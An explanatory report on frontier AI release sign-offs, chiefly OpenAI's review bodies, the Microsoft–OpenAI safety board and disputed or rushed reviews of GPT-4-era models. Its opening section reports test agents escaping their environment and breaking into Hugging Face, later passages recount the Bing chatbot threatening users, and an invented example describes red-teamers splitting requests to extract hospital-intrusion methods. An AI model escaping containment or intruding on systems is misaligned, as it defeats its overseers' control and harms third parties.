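# Have safety sign-offs at frontier AI companies blocked or delayed releases?

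## What is a deployment sign-off, and who can refuse one?

A deployment sign-off is a company's internal approval to release an AI model, or a new feature of one, to users. A named person or body gives it after a safety review. The companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, all describe some form of this process. Nearly everyone involved works for the company that wants to sell the model.

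Deployment sign-offs at AI companies are only a few years old. Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021 to review advanced models. In 2023 OpenAI published a beta version of its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the dangerous abilities it tests for and the safeguards required at each level of danger. As part of the framework, it created a Safety Advisory Group of staff from across the company. Anthropic's counterpart to the framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). In May 2024 OpenAI added a board committee, the Safety and Security Committee, to oversee major releases. In July 2026 OpenAI found that AI agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. By November it had reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it was pausing internal training at times and had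 held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra.

Those holds are the most visible sign that an approval process can end without approval. But a company may hold back a product because it performs badly, costs too much to run or would interfere with another product's launch, and safety is the most flattering reason to give. Judging a particular case requires knowing who had the power to refuse and whether a refusal changed the plan.

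### From training run to release

Regulators and a court case have made more of OpenAI's procedure public than most companies', so this section follows it step by step. In the November 2026 account, OpenAI divides a model's life into three stages. During research, staff train and test the model inside sandboxes, which are sealed computing environments. During internal deployment, employees use it for practical work. During external deployment, people and organisations outside the company can use it. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next.

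Early on, when nobody can be sure how the model will behave, OpenAI relies on containment and monitoring, and it believes frontier training should now run without live internet access. Later it relies more on alignment (how far the model does what its developers intend) and on controls built around the model. It would like formal scrutiny to start earlier still, and in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It conceded that it was aiming for the rigour of aviation or nuclear power but had not reached it.

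The review before a public release begins with capability tests. OpenAI describes its tests most fully in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet Californian and European law. The harms it defines include a single incident that kills more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. For several kinds of danger, the framework sets out three tiers of capability. In cyber offence, a Tier 2 model removes bottlenecks for small organisations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well defended targets. A Tier 3 model can find unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems and build working exploits for them with no human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction. Testers can't stage a real catastrophe, so they run automated evaluations as stand-ins and fix in advance the scores that suggest a model may have reached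 the next tier.

Some of these tests can help rule out that a model has reached a tier, but a high score does not establish that it has. OpenAI also treats one round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do, because people later find better ways to draw out its abilities. So the company adds evidence from outside experts and longer third-party evaluations, then makes what it calls a "holistic judgment". OpenAI writes that in doubtful cases it has treated models as over a threshold because it could not show that they were under it. This approach is cautious, but it depends on the discretion of people who are usually working toward a launch date.

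Part of the added evidence comes from red-teaming, in which a company pays people to make the model misbehave, for example by giving instructions it should refuse or taking an action its user never asked for. OpenAI (2024) reported in a safety update for that year's AI summit in Seoul that more than 70 external experts helped assess the risks of GPT-4o. The company uses red-teamers' findings to design safeguards, which include trained refusals, classifiers (smaller programs that watch for misuse), monitoring, and limits on who gets access.

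Under the April 2025 revision of the framework, staff then write two reports on a model with dangerous abilities, one on its capabilities and one on whether its safeguards work. According to OpenAI's announcement of the revision, the Safety Advisory Group reviews both, assesses the risk that remains with the safeguards in place, and recommends to the company's leadership whether the model is safe enough to deploy. OpenAI may not deploy a model at the "High" capability threshold until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. For a model at "Critical", it must have safeguards in place during development, whatever its release plans. OpenAI also commits to recording why it accepts the remaining risk and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. When the model launches, the company publishes a system card, a report on the safety tests and safeguards.

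In this sequence, a residual risk that is too high delays the release until someone adds enough safeguards to lower the risk, and no step is meant to reject a model permanently. A working process should therefore produce delays and restrictions far more often than cancellations, so a shortage of cancelled models is weak evidence that reviewers have no influence.

### Who recommends and who decides at OpenAI

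OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can recommend against a release but cannot block one. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership, in practice the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, can approve or reject the group's recommendations, and the board committee oversees those decisions. The group's members are OpenAI leaders from different departments. Around the time of the framework's 2025 revision, a company spokesperson told Obsolete, a newsletter that covers AI, that the group's chair was Sandhini Agarwal, who had worked at the company for five years, and that its leadership rotated on one-year terms. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI began preparing another version of the framework in August 2026.

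The people who run the tests have no vote either, and their place in the company is less secure. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* described the break-up of the Preparedness team in the same month, but OpenAI disputed this account.

Outside assessors are advisers too. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Depending on the assessment, they may see unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and OpenAI has promised public reporting. A damning report could embarrass the company into delaying a release, but the decision would still be the company's.

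The Safety and Security Committee is the only body at OpenAI that can refuse a sign-off independently of the chief executive. Its chair is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was an original member but left the committee in 2024. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, added Paul Christiano to the committee. He had worked on AI standards and testing for the US government.

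Accounts of the committee's power differ. In a document for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) stated that the committee has authority "to delay a release until safety concerns are resolved". Kolter described a weaker power in an interview that Fortune (2025) carried in November, saying the committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". If it can only request delays, it depends on the goodwill of the executives it oversees. Days before the interview appeared, however, two state law officers had described the stronger power in writing.

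### The attorneys general's conditions

OpenAI has its headquarters in California and its incorporation in Delaware, and it began as a nonprofit. When it turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation (a company with a stated public mission as well as shareholders) in October 2025, the attorneys general of both states reviewed the plan, and both attached conditions. California's are in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed. Five of them bear on releases:

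- The committee may require safety measures, up to halting the release of a model, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would let the model through.
- It belongs to the nonprofit. A contract between the nonprofit and the corporation must give it "an effective approval right" over the corporation's actions on safety and security, and the attorney general receives a copy.
- On safety and security, the corporation's directors may consider only the mission. They may not weigh the financial interests of stockholders.
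- The chair sits on the nonprofit's board and not on the corporation's, but may attend all the corporation's board and committee meetings and receives the same information. Within a year at least one more director must also serve on the nonprofit's board alone.
- OpenAI must warn the attorney general in advance of any material change to the committee's authority.

Delaware's conditions are very similar. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by legal and advocacy groups critical of the restructuring, matches the two sets clause by clause. The official text, in Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), requires at least two members of the safety committee, counting its chair, to be directors of the nonprofit who do not serve on the corporation's board. Delaware Public Media (2025) described this condition, not quite accurately, as two new independent members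 for the committee. Christiano seems to fill the second place, since he joined the nonprofit's board and is only a nonvoting observer on the corporation's.

The two attorneys general are responsible for enforcement. Kathy Jennings of Delaware told Delaware Public Media that they would monitor OpenAI every quarter and that she would sue if she had to. ITPro reported that Rob Bonta of California sued OpenAI in November 2026 and called the Hugging Face incident one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". He described a culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety, so his complaint goes beyond a single release.

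On paper, then, the committee can refuse, but it is less clear that OpenAI needs its consent. Under the Preparedness Framework, leadership decides and the committee oversees, and in November 2026 OpenAI wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the committee. A power to intervene is weaker than a required signature because someone has to notice the problem in time and choose to act. Not For Private Gain adds that OpenAI has published neither the contract nor the 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority, so outsiders cannot tell which decisions count as "safety and security". The coalition also found no public evidence that the committee, whose members are part-time directors, has its own staff.

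### Has the committee used its power?

Fortune reported that in November 2025 Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings are confidential. In May 2026, he testified at the trial of *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI and its chief executive, that there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that on many other occasions the committee had asked for information or more data before its final review, which delayed the model. He recalled no pushback. Not For Private Gain quotes the transcript of 12 May 2026.

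This is good evidence that the committee has affected timing, because it is sworn, first-hand testimony from the person best placed to know. But Kolter was describing his own committee's diligence, and the public does not know which models he meant, how long they waited or what was wrong with them. Both formal requests came before mid-May 2026, so neither can be a response to the Hugging Face incident, and neither can be the withdrawal of GPT-6.1 Astra in September. When OpenAI announced that withdrawal, its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, explained it, and CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* attributes the decision simply to the company.

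### Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft

Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's RSP, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough for release. Before release, they had to share the decision and the reports behind it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of people with no financial stake in Anthropic who elect some of its directors. The Trust had no vote on the model and could influence releases only indirectly, by changing who sat on the board over time. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped an earlier commitment to pause training if a model's abilities exceeded the company's ability to control it, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted. The 2024 arrangement therefore shows how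 Anthropic designed its sign-off but may not match its current procedure.

The other three companies were vaguer in the frameworks they issued in February 2025. Google DeepMind said that when a model neared a dangerous level of ability, a response plan would go for approval to internal governance bodies such as its AGI Safety Council and its Responsibility and Safety Council, both made up of the company's own people. Meta committed not to release a model it rated "high" risk, and to stop developing one it rated "critical", unless it could reduce the risk. It left the judgement to unnamed senior decision-makers. Microsoft assigned final approval of models with high-risk abilities to executive officers or their delegates. None of the three frameworks gave a body independent of management a veto comparable to the one OpenAI's committee has on paper. All three predate the events of 2026, and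 companies often revise such frameworks.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, the outside assessors and, on individual releases, Anthropic's Trust advise. The people who decide are mostly chief executives and their deputies. An adviser's objection changes a release only if one of those decision-makers accepts it or a board steps in.

### Five outcomes and three tests

"The model passed safety review" can describe very different events. A scale of five steps keeps them apart, ordered roughly by how much the sign-off altered the release:

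1. **Bypassed.** The company released the model, or tested it with users, without the approval its own rules required.
2. **Approved after hurried testing.** The right people approved it, but on tests that the company had squeezed to fit a launch date.
3. **Approved with restrictions.** The model went only to selected users, or with some abilities switched off.
4. **Delayed.** The model came out later than planned.
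5. **Cancelled.** The company dropped the planned release.

Approval on schedule after adequate testing has no separate step. It is the ordinary result, and it would look the same whether or not the reviewers were rigorous.

A release's place on the scale describes what happened to it but not the cause. Three conditions must hold before a restriction, delay or cancellation can be attributed to a sign-off. First, the company must have planned a release, with a date or at least an intended form, because a product with no schedule cannot be delayed. Second, the review must have produced an adverse finding, such as a failed test, a crossed threshold or a safeguard that did not hold. Third, the company must have changed its plan because of that finding, rather than because of poor model performance, high serving costs or a clash with the marketing calendar.

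The third condition is the hardest to check, and not all of the rival causes are commercial. Schwartz, Palazzolo and Efrati reported in *Trump Administration Asks OpenAI to Stagger Release of New Model* that, before GPT-5.6 came out, the administration asked OpenAI to stagger its release over security concerns. If a company staggers a launch after such a request, the resulting limits look the same from outside as limits set by an internal reviewer.

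Kolter's testimony illustrates these tests. The two formal requests imply that releases were planned. They also suggest adverse findings, though he did not describe any. He recalled no resistance, so the plans probably changed, but the published testimony does not establish that. More often, releases were delayed because the committee asked for more data. The review process clearly caused those delays, but the committee may have found nothing wrong, so they do not count as cases of a reviewer catching a danger.

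In an invented example, a company called Northlight tells its customers on 2 March that its model N4 will be available to everyone on 14 April. On 25 March, red-teamers discover that if they break a request into harmless-looking pieces, N4 gives them a working method for getting into hospital record systems in 9 of 20 attempts. On 31 March, the advisory group recommends that Northlight wait until a classifier blocks this technique. The chief executive agrees on 2 April, citing the finding, and moves the launch to 5 May. By 28 April the classifier stops all 20 attempts, and N4 is released on the new date. The sign-off delayed N4 by 21 days, because Northlight had a planned release date and moved it in response to an adverse finding.

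If a supplier also tells Northlight on 1 April that the servers N4 needs will not arrive until 28 April, the company will miss its 14 April date whatever the test results. The servers then account for 14 of the 21 days of delay and the sign-off for only seven, but Northlight could truthfully mention safety in its announcement and leave out the servers.

Different decisions on 2 April would put the case elsewhere on the scale. If the chief executive launches on 14 April with N4's cyber abilities switched off for everyone except vetted security firms, the model is approved with restrictions. If the chief executive reads the recommendation, rejects it and launches N4 unchanged, that is an approval over an objection, not a bypass, because Northlight's rules require the chief executive's approval and the advisory group only advises. It would be a bypass if the product team opened N4 to customers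 on 14 April before the chief executive had decided.

Outsiders would struggle to tell some of these versions apart. If Northlight had never announced the April date, someone who read the system card on 5 May would learn that N4 has a classifier against attacks on hospital systems, but could not tell that the launch had waited three weeks for it.

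## Did the Microsoft–OpenAI safety board control what was released?

OpenAI's earliest approval body was the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), which it set up in 2021 with Microsoft, its largest investor. The board's job was to examine the most capable models before either company released them. Microsoft and OpenAI have worked together since 2019. Microsoft built the supercomputers on which OpenAI trained its models and put those models into its own products, so a new model could reach the public through either company.

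Four disputes from late 2022 to late 2023 bear on whether the board controlled what was released. Much of the evidence comes from former OpenAI staff and directors, several of whom testified in *Musk v. Altman*. Some saw the events they describe, and others heard about them from colleagues.

### How the board was meant to work

Microsoft described the board in a document for the UK government's AI Safety Summit, dated 26 October 2023. Microsoft (2023) said the two companies had agreed on capability thresholds, and that a model that crossed one needed a review before its first release or before its use in a further product ("downstream deployment"). Teams at the companies prepared detailed files for the board on how they had identified, measured and managed the model's risks. The files could include adversarial testing and third-party evaluations. The review also included finding out what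 the model could do.

Microsoft then carried out its own safety review. It tested the model inside the finished product, where it could add filters and limits that the bare model lacked and measure whether they worked. A model therefore needed approval from the joint board and then from Microsoft's own reviewers before it could go into a Microsoft product.

Microsoft told the British government that the board had already reviewed several models, including GPT-4. Microsoft did not name the others, give the outcome of any review, publish the thresholds, list the board's members or explain what happened when the two companies disagreed. People at OpenAI later described the board's approval as required for release, which suggests that the board could refuse. But Microsoft described no way for the board to enforce a refusal against a company that already had the model on its own servers.

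The board also depended on the companies to submit their models for review. Someone had to recognise that a model had crossed a threshold, accept that the planned use counted as a release, and hold the launch until the review was over. An engineer who saw the launch as a small experiment, or a manager who saw the model as a variant of an approved one, might never start a review.

The board's current status is unclear. Microsoft wrote in 2023 that it expected the process to evolve. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Microsoft's 2025 framework neither require nor rule out a joint board.

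### The test in India

In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of the model that became GPT-4 on some users of its Bing search engine in India. The timing fits a February 2023 statement by Jordi Ribas, who led Bing's engineering, that OpenAI had shared its next-generation model with Microsoft in summer 2022. That was more than six months before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023.

That November a user complained on Microsoft's support forum that a Bing chatbot called Sidney had produced insults and, when the user threatened to report it, had replied that nobody would listen. Few people noticed the thread until the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote about it in February 2023. Microsoft told The Verge that month that Sydney was an old codename for a chat feature, based on earlier models, that it had been testing in India since late 2020. The complaint is weak evidence about GPT-4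 because it does not show which model produced the replies.

The allegation that Microsoft had skipped a safety review became public on 4 June 2024, in a New York Times article by Kevin Roose about OpenAI insiders who thought the company was reckless. Roose's source was Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI and resigned that spring. Kokotajlo had heard from others that Microsoft ran the Indian test without the DSB's approval. He also said that the board found out through reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and did nothing to stop Microsoft from extending the technology to more users. In his experience, OpenAI's safety procedures rarely slowed anything down. Members of Congress Warren and Trahan later cited the article in a letter to Altman.

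Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, at first told the Times that the tests in India had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft had first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board had approved it. After the article was published, Microsoft reversed its position. Shaw said that Bing had run small "flights", Microsoft's word for trials on a fraction of live traffic, which mixed in results from an early version of the model that became GPT-4. He added that the safety board had not reviewed these flights beforehand but had approved them later.

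This correction is the strongest evidence about the test, because Microsoft had reason to stand by its denial but instead conceded both key facts, the model's identity and the missing review. It also suggests that Microsoft kept poor track of what it had shown to users, since its spokesman gave the wrong answer 18 months after the event. Shaw's mention of a "predecessor" is harder to reconcile with the 2021 founding date in Microsoft's own document, but he may have meant only that the same process once had another name.

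Later reports described how OpenAI's directors learned of the test. In March 2025 the Wall Street Journal published an extract from a book by its reporter Keach Hagey, in which an OpenAI employee stops a director on the way out of a long board meeting and mentions the skipped approval. In April 2026 a New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI #16*, identified the director as Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. The employee asked her whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had briefed the board for hours without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, told the magazine, "It just was kind of completely ignored."

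So at least some OpenAI staff knew that Microsoft had missed a required step, and thought it serious enough to call a breach, before the directors had heard anything. It is less certain that they knew in time to object. Madhyamam, an Indian newspaper, summarised the New Yorker's investigation as saying that OpenAI had advised against the test, that Microsoft went ahead without clearance, and that nobody told OpenAI's leadership about the test at the time. The first and last of these claims can both be true only if the advice came from people below the leadership, or if "leadership" here means the directors. The difference matters for judging Altman, because he could not have concealed a test he did not know about. The New Yorker wrote that he "neglected to mention" it, which implies that he knew.

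The accounts also disagree about which model it was. The New Yorker called it an early version of ChatGPT, but Microsoft's correction and the trial testimony refer to the model that became GPT-4. ChatGPT ran on an older model when OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022. Microsoft is the better authority here because it ran the model in question.

Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified on 7 May 2026 that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the DSB had evaluated it, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. She did not think the model itself posed a huge risk, but she was concerned about the precedent, because the company needed processes that people followed reliably before the technology became more powerful. OpenAI's lawyers got her to agree that, in her "speculative opinion",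 OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of xAI, Musk's AI company, though this does not bear on what happened in India.

The jury saw parts of McCauley's video deposition the same day. Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, reported that she said Altman's behaviour had caused repeated crises and that the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what he told them. Its report does not mention India, so the New Yorker remains the main source for the conversation after the board meeting.

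The trial in India meets only the first of the three conditions for crediting a sign-off with changing a release. Microsoft clearly planned the trial, but the DSB did not review it beforehand, so there were no findings, and nobody has described a change to it after the DSB looked at it. Judging by Microsoft's own correction, the trial bypassed the board.

Users had already seen the model's answers when the board approved the test, so the board could only decide whether the test should continue or grow. Neither company has published the rule, so it remains possible that a small test counts as an experiment and not a release, and that Microsoft broke no rule. But the users were members of the public, and Microsoft's document puts the review before a model's *first* release. When Shaw corrected the record, he said that the approval came later and did not claim that a test of this size needed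 no approval.

### The public launch of Bing chat

Microsoft opened its new Bing, with a GPT-4 chatbot, to people on a waiting list on 7 February 2023. This launch is easily confused with the test in India because both put an OpenAI model into Bing before GPT-4's own release. But Microsoft says the February version did go through review. Shaw said so in a statement he later had to correct, but the correction did not change this part.

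In June 2023 Tom Dotan and Deepa Seetharaman of the Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft early that year against rushing GPT-4 into Bing without more training. OpenAI thought more training would reduce the inaccurate and bizarre answers. Microsoft went ahead. The second-hand claim that OpenAI advised against the test in India is similar enough to this report that someone may have attached the February warning to the wrong event.

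The warning proved accurate. Within days of the launch, users published conversations in which the chatbot threatened them, insisted on the wrong year or, in a long exchange with Roose, declared its love for him. On 17 February, ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited users to five turns per conversation and 50 turns a day, explaining that very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering.

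In its October 2023 document, Microsoft presented the limits on conversation length as one of its steps to manage risk, alongside classifiers, links to sources and a gradual release. It also described extensive red-teaming with OpenAI and several rounds of testing on Bing before the preview. All of that may be accurate, but Microsoft added the limits after users had found the problem, so they can't be credited to either the joint review or Microsoft's own.

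Microsoft counted releasing the chatbot gradually, first to people on a waiting list and later to everyone, as a safety measure. This gave Microsoft time to correct the chatbot while fewer people were using it. But it also suited Microsoft because the company had to ration expensive computing and wanted publicity. Microsoft moved people up the waiting list faster if they installed the Bing app and made Microsoft's products the default on their computers. It would have had little reason to choose testers that way if its main worry was exposing people to an unpredictable model.

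By the three tests, there was a planned release and, if the Journal's sources were right, an adverse judgement from OpenAI, which had built the model, but the judgement did not change the plan. It is unclear whether OpenAI delivered it through the DSB or in ordinary talks between partners. No published account reports that OpenAI's representatives objected at the board and that the board approved the launch anyway, which would show that one company could not use the board to stop the other. The launch counts as an approved release, with restrictions whose cause is uncertain.

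### The GPT-4 features Altman told the directors about

In the winter of 2022, at about the time of the Indian test, Altman told OpenAI's board that the DSB had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director who worked on AI policy, later learned that it had approved only one. Hagey was the first to report this, and the details here come from the summary of her account in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*.

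The New Yorker's account is close to Hagey's. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*, Farrow wrote that Altman told the directors in late 2022 that a safety panel had approved features of a forthcoming model. Toner asked for the documentation and found that the panel had not approved the most controversial features. Gizmodo shortened this to a claim that Altman had misreported the approval of GPT-4 as a whole, which would be a far more serious charge. The other accounts do not support that claim. They concern features, and Microsoft later listed GPT-4 among the models the DSB had reviewed.

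Both versions seem to rest on what Toner discovered, so they are not independent evidence. They do agree in detail, however, and the New Yorker's reporters had internal documents as well as interviews. The paperwork Toner requested would settle the matter, but OpenAI has not published it. It could also show whether Altman lied or mistook a request for approval, or a favourable conversation with a board member, for the approval itself. Either way, the directors had the same problem, because they relied on him to tell them what the DSB had decided.

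Toner made that complaint publicly in May 2024. She told The TED AI Show that Altman had made it hard for the directors to do their job by "withholding information, misrepresenting things" and sometimes lying outright (Fortune, 2024). She also said he had given them inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes. Her best-known example is that the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch on Twitter. It shows that OpenAI did not consult them on the launch, but nobody has pointed to a rule in 2022 that required it to, so the example is not evidence of a missing sign-off.

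The two unapproved features matter more to the question of control than Altman's mistake. If Hagey and Toner are right, the DSB had at least received three proposals and had approved only one. This is the nearest thing in the public record to the board withholding approval, but it doesn't show that the board refused the other two. The DSB may have found a danger in them, asked for more evidence, or not yet reached them on its agenda. The accounts also don't include whether OpenAI held the two features back, which would be a delay, changed them, or released them anyway, which would be a bypass. The only test for a blocked or delayed release that the features meet on this evidence is that somebody was planning to release them.

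### Did GPT-4 Turbo skip its review?

On 6 May 2026 the jury in *Musk v. Altman* watched a video deposition by Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer until 2024. She testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the DSB. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) reports that she answered "No" when asked whether he was telling the truth. Futurism's *Under Oath* likewise describes her testimony as saying that Altman incorrectly claimed the lawyers had cleared the model to bypass the board.

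Murati had doubted what she heard and gone to Jason Kwon, who joined OpenAI as general counsel in 2021 and is now its chief strategy officer. She found "misalignment" between Kwon and Sam Altman, saying that "what Jason was saying and what Sam was saying were not the same thing." According to Gizmodo's summary of the New Yorker investigation, the general counsel replied that he was "confused where sam got that impression".

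Peters does not name the model, but it was almost certainly GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper and faster version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced on 6 November 2023. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, included the same episode in a 52-page memo he sent to the independent directors before they dismissed Altman on 17 November. One section is titled "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". The *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* shows that when OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, questioned him about that section on 1 October 2025, she called it "the Turbo matter" and asked about GPT-4 Turbo by name.

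Accounts differ on whether the model was reviewed in the end. Piedmont Exedra reported that at trial on 7 May, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman had released it without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none. Molo was questioning David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side was paying $1,500 an hour as an expert on nonprofit governance. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe, because safety was central to OpenAI's mission.

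Molo asked Schizer to assume certain facts and say what would follow if Molo proved them, so the exchange is not evidence of what happened. Readers of a trial summary can easily mistake the assumption for testimony.

Sutskever's deposition does not support the claim either. Eddy asked him whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB, and he answered, "I don't know." He had not spoken to Kwon about it, and every screenshot in that section of his memo came from Murati. When asked whether Altman had supported or opposed a review, he said he had thought he knew at the time but had only second-hand knowledge. He said the experience had taught him "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this". He did not withdraw the accusation, and when Eddy asked if he had since learned facts that changed his view, he said no.

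Murati is therefore the only one of the three who was there, and her account contradicts Molo's. She testified that she made sure the model went through the board, to be safe. Molo put his version to Schizer the day after the jury heard hers. Unless other evidence turns up, hers is the account to accept, and it means GPT-4 Turbo got its review because a senior executive checked what the chief executive had told her.

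Murati's phrase "went through the board" leaves open when the review happened, what the board found, whether it asked for changes and whether the launch waited for it. In the Indian case, the DSB gave its approval after the model had already reached users. Murati was describing a dispute over procedure, and she told the court that her criticism of Altman was "completely management related".

There was also a reasonable argument for an exemption. GPT-4 had already gone before the DSB, and if a cheaper, faster version did not cross a new capability threshold, a lawyer could conclude that the companies' agreement did not require a second review. But small changes to a model can alter its behaviour, and a company could avoid review indefinitely by calling each new model a variant of the last. Murati testified that OpenAI's lawyers had not given the opinion Altman attributed to them, but her testimony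 does not settle whether an exemption was justified.

GPT-4 Turbo meets one of the three tests because it had a planned release, but no adverse finding or change to the release's date or form is known. It therefore cannot count as a case in which the DSB altered a release. It came close to being a bypass of the board, but on Murati's account it was not one.

### What Altman, OpenAI and Microsoft have answered

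Microsoft has responded most specifically about India, first issuing a denial and then correcting it. It has maintained that the version it released in February had approval.

Altman's published answers mostly address the general charge that he is dishonest. When The Verge asked him why the directors had lost trust in him in 2023, he said it would be "a better question for them". The New Yorker reported that when the directors pressed him to admit a pattern of deception, in a call after his dismissal, he said, "I can't change my personality." Altman told the magazine that he did not recall the remark. According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), he argued in his trial testimony that only a for-profit structure could raise the money for safe and powerful AI, and that Musk had wanted to profit from OpenAI and control it. If true, this would weaken Musk's case, but it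 would not explain why Murati heard different things from Altman and Kwon.

OpenAI's defence has concentrated on the quality of the evidence. Eddy questioned Sutskever about his memo and established that he had repeated what Murati told him without checking it with the people involved. This was effective against Sutskever but is less so against Murati, because she had both conversations herself. She runs Thinking Machines Lab, which competes with OpenAI, so she has a motive to damage it. But she also went against her own side of the story by criticising the directors' decision to dismiss Altman, which she said had put OpenAI at "catastrophic risk of falling apart".

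OpenAI has also relied on an outside investigation by the law firm WilmerHale, which a committee of new directors hired after Altman's return. In March 2024, OpenAI announced that the investigation had found that the former board fired Altman because trust between him and the directors had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or security. OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, pointed to that finding when Toner spoke out two months later. Sutskever, whom the investigators had interviewed, testified that he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor or Larry Summers, the two directors in charge of the investigation.

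The finding concerns why the directors acted, not whether the DSB controlled releases. Directors can lose trust in a chief executive partly because he gave them wrong information about safety approvals, without believing that any product was dangerous. OpenAI published a summary but no full report, so outsiders cannot see whether WilmerHale examined the three GPT-4 features or the exchange over GPT-4 Turbo. The New Yorker's reporters had seen Sutskever's memos and a separate set of notes by Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic. They wrote that neither collection contained a "smoking gun", and that someone might shrug at any one of the alleged deceptions.

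## Was safety testing cut short to meet launch dates?

GPT-4o, a model that handles text, images and sound, was OpenAI's first major launch under the beta version of its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI tested the model for catastrophic risks and launched a text version on 13 May 2024. According to people inside the company, its leaders set the launch date first, and testers had to fit their work into the remaining days.

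### GPT-4o's week of tests

In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressure to speed through new catastrophic-risk tests to meet a May launch date set by the company's leaders, according to three people familiar with the matter. Before testing began, the company invited employees to a party to celebrate the model. Employees objected to the schedule, but the testers had to fit the evaluations into a single week. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said.

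The party is weak evidence because OpenAI could have canceled it. Staff also expected GPT-4o to pass, with reason, since it only matched GPT-4 Turbo on English text and code. But according to the Post, they were dismayed that OpenAI treated its new procedure as an afterthought. The problem may have started before GPT-4o. William Saunders, a research engineer who left in February 2024, described a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates.

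A member of the preparedness team, which ran the tests, gave the Post a more favourable account, also anonymously. He said he had seen in April that time would be short and had agreed on a "fallback plan" with company leaders, including Mira Murati. If the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. A few weeks before the launch, the team began dry runs so that it could start testing as soon as it had the final model. It booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, and warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to analyse the results.

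He said the week was long enough to complete the tests, but he conceded that the schedule was "squeezed" and that the team was rethinking its whole method. OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been stressful for its teams. She added that OpenAI had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work and would allow more time in future. Before the Post's story appeared, OpenAI had already written in its update for the Seoul summit, eight days after the launch, that it needed to "introduce additional time for safety testing before major launches", which suggests it was not satisfied with its schedule.

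*Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model* (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, Fortune, 2024) gave a harsher account from unnamed sources. One said the teams had nine days and worked more than 20 hours a day. Safety staff pleaded with Murati for more time, but she said the date could not move. The sources said OpenAI wanted to draw attention away from Google's developer conference on 14 May, where Google was due to present new AI features.

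OpenAI told Fortune that only its own safety and readiness processes determine its release dates. That is hard to reconcile with the preparedness team member's statement to the Post that his team was rehearsing for a May launch before it had the final model. OpenAI's leaders must therefore have chosen the date before anyone could know whether that model was ready. Google's conference is a plausible reason for that date, but only anonymous sources have cited it.

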